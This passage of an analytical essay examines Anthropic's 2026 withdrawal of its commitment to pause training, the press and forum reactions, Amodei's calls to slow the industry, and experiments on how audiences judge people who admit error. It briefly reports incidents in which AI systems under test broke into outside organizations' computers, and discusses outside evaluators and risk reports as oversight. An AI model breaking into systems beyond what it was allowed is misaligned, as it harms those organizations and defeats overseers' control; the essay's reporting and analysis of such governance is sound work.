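The best evidence concerns what Anthropic told policymakers, because it is in writing. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's account that people merely got the wrong impression. Anthropic's words "We commit to pause training" were explicit, although Karnofsky calls the old commitments "implied" and Anthropic's 2023 announcement did say that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

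### Whether Anthropic should have seen the problem coming

In 2023, people already foresaw competitive pressure. METR, which had helped invent responsible scaling policies, asked in its first post about them what would happen if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if the danger from others was too great, provided the company said openly that its own work was no longer safe. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, another 2023 post, warned that a pause in the West alone would have "more ambiguous" effects than a global one. Anthropic's footnote about a race to the bottom shows that it had also considered competitors and decided that their behaviour was no excuse.

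So reckless competitors were not a new circumstance. Anthropic has a better case on politics, because nobody could be sure in 2023 that governments would do so little. Karnofsky had hoped these policies would help build support for laws that applied to everyone. An Anthropic researcher argued similarly in *RSPs are pauses done right* that the policies were a concrete first step for people who wanted a pause. In the 2026 discussion, critics quoted one person's old comments as a promise. That person replied that the plan had always depended heavily on turning such policies into regulation, and that people should now expect less from it.

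### Is a revisable policy a promise?

Anthropic's main defence is that the policy was "always planned to be a living document". The first version partly supports this. In it, Anthropic wrote that the framework "will evolve over time" and left the higher safety levels undefined because it expected to learn more.

But in the same sentence Anthropic said it wanted to establish "clear expectations and accountability". It also expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or slightly modifying a test. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected the thresholds and tests to change, but would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to withdraw its commitment to pause without the emergency it had described.

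One critic argued that people haven't committed to anything if they can change the commitment anytime, and that Anthropic should have said it was publishing an internal document for information only. Karnofsky replied that "anytime" was the wrong word because the rewrite took a year of hard work. He added that his other big projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

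A company that publishes a revisable policy still promises to follow it while it is in force and to announce any changes. Anthropic announced this change, and Karnofsky says the company had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. It also withdrew the commitment before it had to pause, which gave people time to adjust their plans. But its leaders could already see the demanding thresholds approaching, and a commitment to sacrifice something is worth little if the company can cancel it once the sacrifice looks likely. "Broken promise" is a fair description for people whom Anthropic had encouraged to count on the pause, including the British government, though it is less fair for anyone who had read the escape clause in version 2.

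Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the escape clause later, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third. Karnofsky had considered relying on the escape clause but decided that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used it, so other companies would learn only that they could drop such commitments when they became inconvenient. He may be right, but other companies could learn the same thing from version 3.0, which withdrew the commitment.

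### Reception

The press in February 2026 presented the change as a retreat. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer's was "The end of voluntary pauses". But in September, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* still described the policy as a set of safeguards that "must be introduced" when models reach certain thresholds. Readers who relied on such articles would not have known about the change, so it would not have lowered their trust in Anthropic.

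Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view but became more positive as they studied the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also pointed out that Anthropic writes its own goals and judges its own progress. They thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the problem really was that no company could stop alone.

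On LessWrong, a few people welcomed the new policy, and one wrote that relying on unilateral commitments had turned out to be a bad approach. Another conceded that a critic's 2023 view of such policies had held up better than their own. Others were unhappy. One said that Anthropic would find it as hard to recommend rules it doesn't follow as a meat-eater would to preach veganism. Another was astonished that people had written so much about the decision without mentioning that both Amodei and Karnofsky's wife stood to become very rich when Anthropic listed its shares.

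Less is known about how Anthropic's employees reacted. Karnofsky wrote that they had debated whether the new goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause. He also wrote that it was common to accept the new policy reluctantly and feel sad about it, but called himself "affirmatively excited".

### The partial pauses of August 2026

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The pauses followed incidents in which AI systems being tested broke into outside organizations' computers. On 18 August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

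Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He may still be right, since both companies were reacting to incidents and neither stopped all its training. Anthropic did stop some work, though critics had feared it would never stop for safety reasons without the old commitment. It chose what to stop and when to resume, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait until specified safeguards were ready.

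Anthropic also roughly kept to its new reporting schedule, publishing a first Risk Report with version 3.0 and another in August. It continued to revise the policy and lists three further versions by the end of May. A fourth, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July and still has the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In 2023 Anthropic had led people to expect frequent small revisions, but they make it harder for outsiders to know what it is committed to at any given time.

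### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He said circumstances had changed, because AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the recent incidents had shown how badly agents could behave. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he still thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature, because the models of that time were too limited to teach researchers much about the danger.

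He proposed three steps, which Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out in detail:

- **Outside evaluators.** They would work inside AI companies with desks, badges and access comparable to that of internal risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.
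- **Common limits.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, for which they would need an exemption from US antitrust law.
- **International agreement.** Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's reporter called this a serious measure but pointed out that it lets other people check what Anthropic does without slowing anything down. Amodei was therefore still following the reasoning of version 3.0, in which Anthropic accepts scrutiny regardless of what others do but slows down only alongside them. The evaluators do address one of Williams and Freund's complaints. In a sentence Ball quotes, Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

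In February, one of the LessWrong critics wished that Amodei would tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating political will as beyond his control. Seven months later, he had done much of this. In June he had also published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly political institutions respond to AI, and argued for giving governments the power to intervene when companies release dangerous systems.

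Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view that the race is not a problem of coordination, though a competitor gives up very little by agreeing in public. It fits better with his other claim that people listen to a call for restraint when it comes from a leader in the race. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He found that readers' reactions ranged from seeing the essay as marketing before the stock-market listing to thinking its proposal went nowhere near far enough.

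A few days before the essay appeared, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's reporter thought Amodei's diagnosis matched Coxon's point by point and that the two men differed only on the remedy. Coxon's complaint was about the whole industry, so his resignation is weak evidence of how employees felt about Anthropic withdrawing its commitment to pause.

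### Whether trust returned

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November, the month Anthropic listed on the stock market. He proposed principles for AI legislation and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. He admitted to many mistakes but thought Anthropic's record supported its strategy. He said the company had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

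In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but said that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He considered even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the danger, so he saw little benefit in other companies copying those practices while Anthropic raced them to superintelligence.

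He objects to the whole strategy, so restoring the old commitment probably wouldn't satisfy him. It might satisfy people who complained in February that they had relied on it, but Amodei didn't restore it in his September essay or at the stock-market listing. At the listing he promised to pace training and deployment, but without the thresholds and required safeguards that would let an outsider check whether Anthropic had kept its word.

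## How audiences judge people who admit error

Researchers have run experiments that isolate the effect of admitting a mistake, which nobody can do with the five real cases. Most of the experiments below are about scientists, and their results mostly favour admitting mistakes. But in a set of experiments about a business decision, participants trusted people more if they refused to give up on a failing project.

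### Scientists whose findings fail

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults. Respondents read that "Researcher X" had found and published an interesting result, then rated X's ability and ethics against the average researcher's. They rated X again after reading each of eight versions of what happened next.

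The table gives the change from the first rating for four of the sequels. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed to get the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
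| X repeated the study, failed to get the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing a failure helped X's reputation for ability about as much as having the result confirmed, and helped X's reputation for ethics more. Respondents also thought better of X for accepting another researcher's failure to get the result, or for running a new study to find out why. They thought worse of X for criticizing the other researcher's study. Moving on hurt X's reputation most, even though respondents had no sign that the result was wrong.

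Smaller samples of 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the psychologists were more forgiving about moving on. The psychologists preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results, but expected the latter to find and keep a job more easily. So these ratings partly reflect how people think they should judge scientists, which may differ from how they hire them.

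Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, put similar scenarios to 281 published scientists. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt someone's reputation. Admitting error did less harm than not admitting it, a more modest result than the gains Ebersole and colleagues found.

### Admission compared with silence

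In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) asked 337 German speakers to read an interview with a fictional psychologist. He either volunteered that he now doubted one of his old studies or said he had no doubts about it. He then said he would adopt many, some or none of the reforms psychologists were discussing, such as making their data public.

Expressing doubts made Romberg seem more honest and well-meaning, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in those ratings after controlling for his position on reform, which explained about 36%. Readers trusted him about as much when he promised some reforms as when he promised many.

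The first study did not show whether doubts had helped Romberg or denial had hurt him, so the team ran a second in which some of the researchers being judged said nothing either way. On a six-point scale of integrity and goodwill, 288 readers rated a researcher who expressed doubts 5.00 on average, one who said nothing 4.79, and one who called his findings definite 4.23. The difference between doubts and silence could be due to chance. In a separate interview, a researcher who promised reforms scored 4.98, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided and 4.03 for one who refused.

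These results are a problem for the credit view, because self-criticism had no clear advantage over keeping quiet. Sceptics also have good reason to complain about audiences, because readers rewarded a promise to reform before the researcher had reformed anything, and they hardly cared how much he promised.

Altenmüller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted having overgeneralized research results. Readers found him more honest but less expert. Romberg's admission did not lower his perceived expertise, perhaps because he said his "current methodological knowledge" had revealed the weaknesses. Readers could take this as a sign that he had learned something, whereas the blogger seemed to have been careless.

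### Citations after a retraction

Survey respondents have nothing at stake when they admire a fictional scientist. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied what working scientists do when a colleague's paper turns out to be wrong. They used a database of over 26 million articles to follow authors who had a single retraction, meaning a journal had formally withdrawn one of their papers. The main sample had 667 retracted papers, 1,737 authors and 45,039 of their earlier papers, none of them retracted. They matched each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at the same rate, then compared citations after the retraction.

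When a paper was retracted for an error its authors hadn't reported themselves, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five or more. When the authors had reported the error, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss. The retracted paper itself lost over 80% of its yearly citations in the long run, whoever had reported the error.

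The study by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence here that admitting error protects a reputation among experts, but it isn't an experiment. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may be more innocuous or easier to explain. An honest calculation error is much easier to report than fraud, so researchers who reported themselves probably differed from those who didn't in what they had done wrong. Only 22% of the retractions in the database were self-reported.

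Errors that nobody formally records seem to carry very little penalty. According to *Self-correction in science*, a later citation study, retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but research on findings that fail to replicate suggests a much weaker effect, if any.

### Trust in people who persist

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested how people react to a chief executive who has completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launches a better one. Half of the 429 participants read that the executive spent the money to finish the inferior product, and the rest read that the executive cut the company's losses.

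Economists would usually recommend stopping, because money already spent cannot be recovered. Yet participants rated the executive who carried on higher for integrity (d = 0.41) and benevolence (d = 0.40) than the one who stopped. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant judging the persistent executive would give a higher integrity rating than a random participant judging the other executive about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if persistence made no difference. The effect on perceived ability was smaller and could have been chance. Participants also thought the persistent executive was funnier, which suggests that some of them liked that person more.

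A second experiment used real money. Each of 602 participants received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the stranger would decide how much to give back. Participants sent 60% of the bonus to someone who had chosen to finish the product and 47% to someone who had chosen to stop.

These strangers were fictitious, so the team ran a third experiment to test whether real people who persist deserve the extra trust. Among 1,589 people who made the choice themselves, those who persisted returned 35% of the money and the others 31%. The difference is small, but it means that observers had some basis for trusting people who persisted more.

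In a dissertation, Umphres (2020) reported that observers saw people as more competent and warm for going ahead with a bad investment if they had already put something into it, but as less competent and warm if they had not. Observers seem to admire people for finishing what they started. If so, they would judge an organization more harshly for abandoning an old programme than for turning down the same programme when it was new.

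### Changing one's mind when the facts are clear

John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in another business setting. They studied 84 entrepreneurs who pitched their companies to investors and then answered questions, some of which contradicted their claims. Only 20 changed their position. John and colleagues report that these 20 were 5.87 times more likely to reach the final, but that figure is an odds ratio. It implies that 11 of the 20 reached the final, compared with 11 of the other 64, which makes them about three times as likely to get through. Entrepreneurs who respond well to criticism may also have better companies, so changing position may not have caused their success.

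In an experiment with 311 online participants, a moderator pointed out that an entrepreneur had forgotten labour costs, which would lower his projected profits by 5%. Participants rated the entrepreneur's intelligence at 5.13 out of 7 if he corrected the figure and 3.97 if he insisted he was right. Correcting it made him seem less confident (4.50 compared with 5.65), but participants were still more willing to send him through to the next round.

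Whether people preferred a candidate who had changed their mind depended on the job. When 186 people chose between two candidates, 73% of those hiring an engineer preferred the one who had changed position in an unrelated debate, compared with 49% of those hiring a motivational speaker.

Francesca Gino's co-authorship is a reason to read this paper more carefully. In 2023, a co-author of another of her papers announced on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint work, that the paper was being retracted at Harvard Business School's request. An investigation had found unexplained discrepancies in data that Gino had collected and analysed. All three of her co-authors on the paper about changing one's mind responded to the website's request for information, and the paper's entry lists no studies run by Gino. That is reassuring, but Many Co-Authors does not check the answers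 it publishes, and the entry counts three studies while the paper reports five. The results are worth considering, but no conclusion should depend on them alone.

### What might reconcile the findings

The findings conflict partly because the studies use the word "integrity" differently. Altenmüller and colleagues measured it with pairs of adjectives such as honest and dishonest. Dorison and colleagues started from a theory in which integrity also includes consistency over time and a match between words and actions. An executive who cancels a product may be honest and still seem disloyal to the people who were counting on it. The same reversal can therefore make an organization seem more honest but less reliable.

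People may also apply different standards to beliefs and commitments, expecting beliefs to follow the evidence but commitments to survive setbacks. This could explain both sets of results, since the scientists and entrepreneurs corrected a claim, whereas the executive abandoned a project. It is only a guess, and to test it researchers would have to keep the person and the evidence the same and vary whether the person had promised to finish. If the guess is right, MIRI had an easier task in 2020, when it revised its opinion of its own research, than Anthropic had in 2026, when it withdrew a promise.

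The judgment also depends on what audiences expect of the person's job. People expect scientists to correct themselves, but they want motivational speakers to sound certain. MIRI moved from research, where admitting doubt is a virtue, to public advocacy, where it may be a handicap.

The results about silence also conflict. In the survey by Ebersole and colleagues, a researcher who moved on without checking was rated worse than one who dismissed a failure, but Altenmüller and colleagues found no clear harm from saying nothing. This may be because the two groups had different information. Survey respondents learned that the researcher had decided not to check, and they also rated more commendable responses in the same session. Readers of the interview saw only one version of it and had no reason to suspect that the researcher was leaving anything out.

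### How far the results transfer

Most participants knew nothing about the person they were judging. Ebersole and colleagues say they didn't test the effect of an existing reputation or rival camps defending and attacking a finding. Both matter on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where many users had opinions about MIRI or OpenAI long before any announcement. Someone who already distrusts an organization can treat an admission of error as proof that their distrust was justified.

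The experiments also cover only a single mistake and a single reaction. Dorison and colleagues warn that their results might change if people dealt with each other repeatedly. Lu and colleagues found larger losses for authors with several retractions, so audiences probably become less forgiving after repeated errors. Repeated dealings should also make promises of reform less effective, because people can remember the last promise and check whether it was kept. An experiment that ends a few minutes after the promise can't measure this.

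Clear evidence may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Nobody can show that MIRI should have published its research, or that Open Philanthropy should have refused OpenAI, as plainly as they can show that a business plan left out labour costs. John and colleagues found that their result reversed for matters of opinion, where people who changed their minds seemed less intelligent. If the audience regards AI strategy as a matter of opinion, an organization that changes course could look weak even when it has good reasons.

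The mistakes in these experiments also did little harm to anyone. Participants judged a doubtful study of group size or an unprofitable product, and they had not chosen a career because of it. People who relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause had something at stake, so they may care less about how gracefully the company explained itself.

In an organization, the person who admits a mistake may not have made it. Karnofsky, for example, criticized a policy that Anthropic had adopted more than a year before he joined. The study with the fictional executive comes closest to this situation, but participants judged the executive, not the company.

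### What the findings predict

The predictions in this table are extrapolations, since none of the five studies compares all three responses.

| Study | Open admission of error | Changed-circumstances reason | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebersole and colleagues | Ratings of ability and ethics rise | Helps if it follows a real investigation; hurts if it sounds like a dismissal | Ratings fall if people notice that nobody checked |
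| Altenmüller and colleagues | About as much trust as silence, and more with a promise of reform | Costs trust if the organization says it has no doubts about its earlier decision | Little or no cost |
| Lu and colleagues | The failed project loses standing but other work doesn't | Little protection if someone later finds an error that the reason left out | A lasting loss if someone else exposes the error |
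| Dorison and colleagues | Less trust, because the organization has given up | Less trust, even if the reason is true | No loss while the organization carries on |
| John and colleagues | Seems more intelligent but less confident, if the facts are clear | The same, if people can check the new facts | Seems confident but unintelligent, if the contrary facts are public |

The prediction for an open admission is less certain than it looks, because few of these people said that their original decision had been wrong given what they could have known. Romberg said only that he knew more than he used to, and Researcher X only reported a new result. The blogger came closer to admitting error in this sense, and readers thought him less expert for it. An organization that makes such an admission should therefore expect to gain a reputation for honesty and lose some of its reputation for competence.

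Citing changed circumstances may protect an organization less than its leaders hope. The executive who stopped had an excellent reason, because a competitor had just released a better product. Participants could see that nobody had made a mistake, but they still trusted that executive less. However, the executive didn't explain or apologize, and either might have helped.

Keeping quiet about an error is attractive when exposure is unlikely. In the citation data, a retracted paper lost an average of 2.88 citations a year, and an author who hadn't reported the error lost another 2.36 across earlier papers. Suppose that an author who reports an error loses only the 2.88, while one who hides it loses the full 5.24 if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. An author who cared only about citations would then do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of discovery was below 55%. The chance may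 be far lower for a charity that made its important decisions in confidential board meetings.
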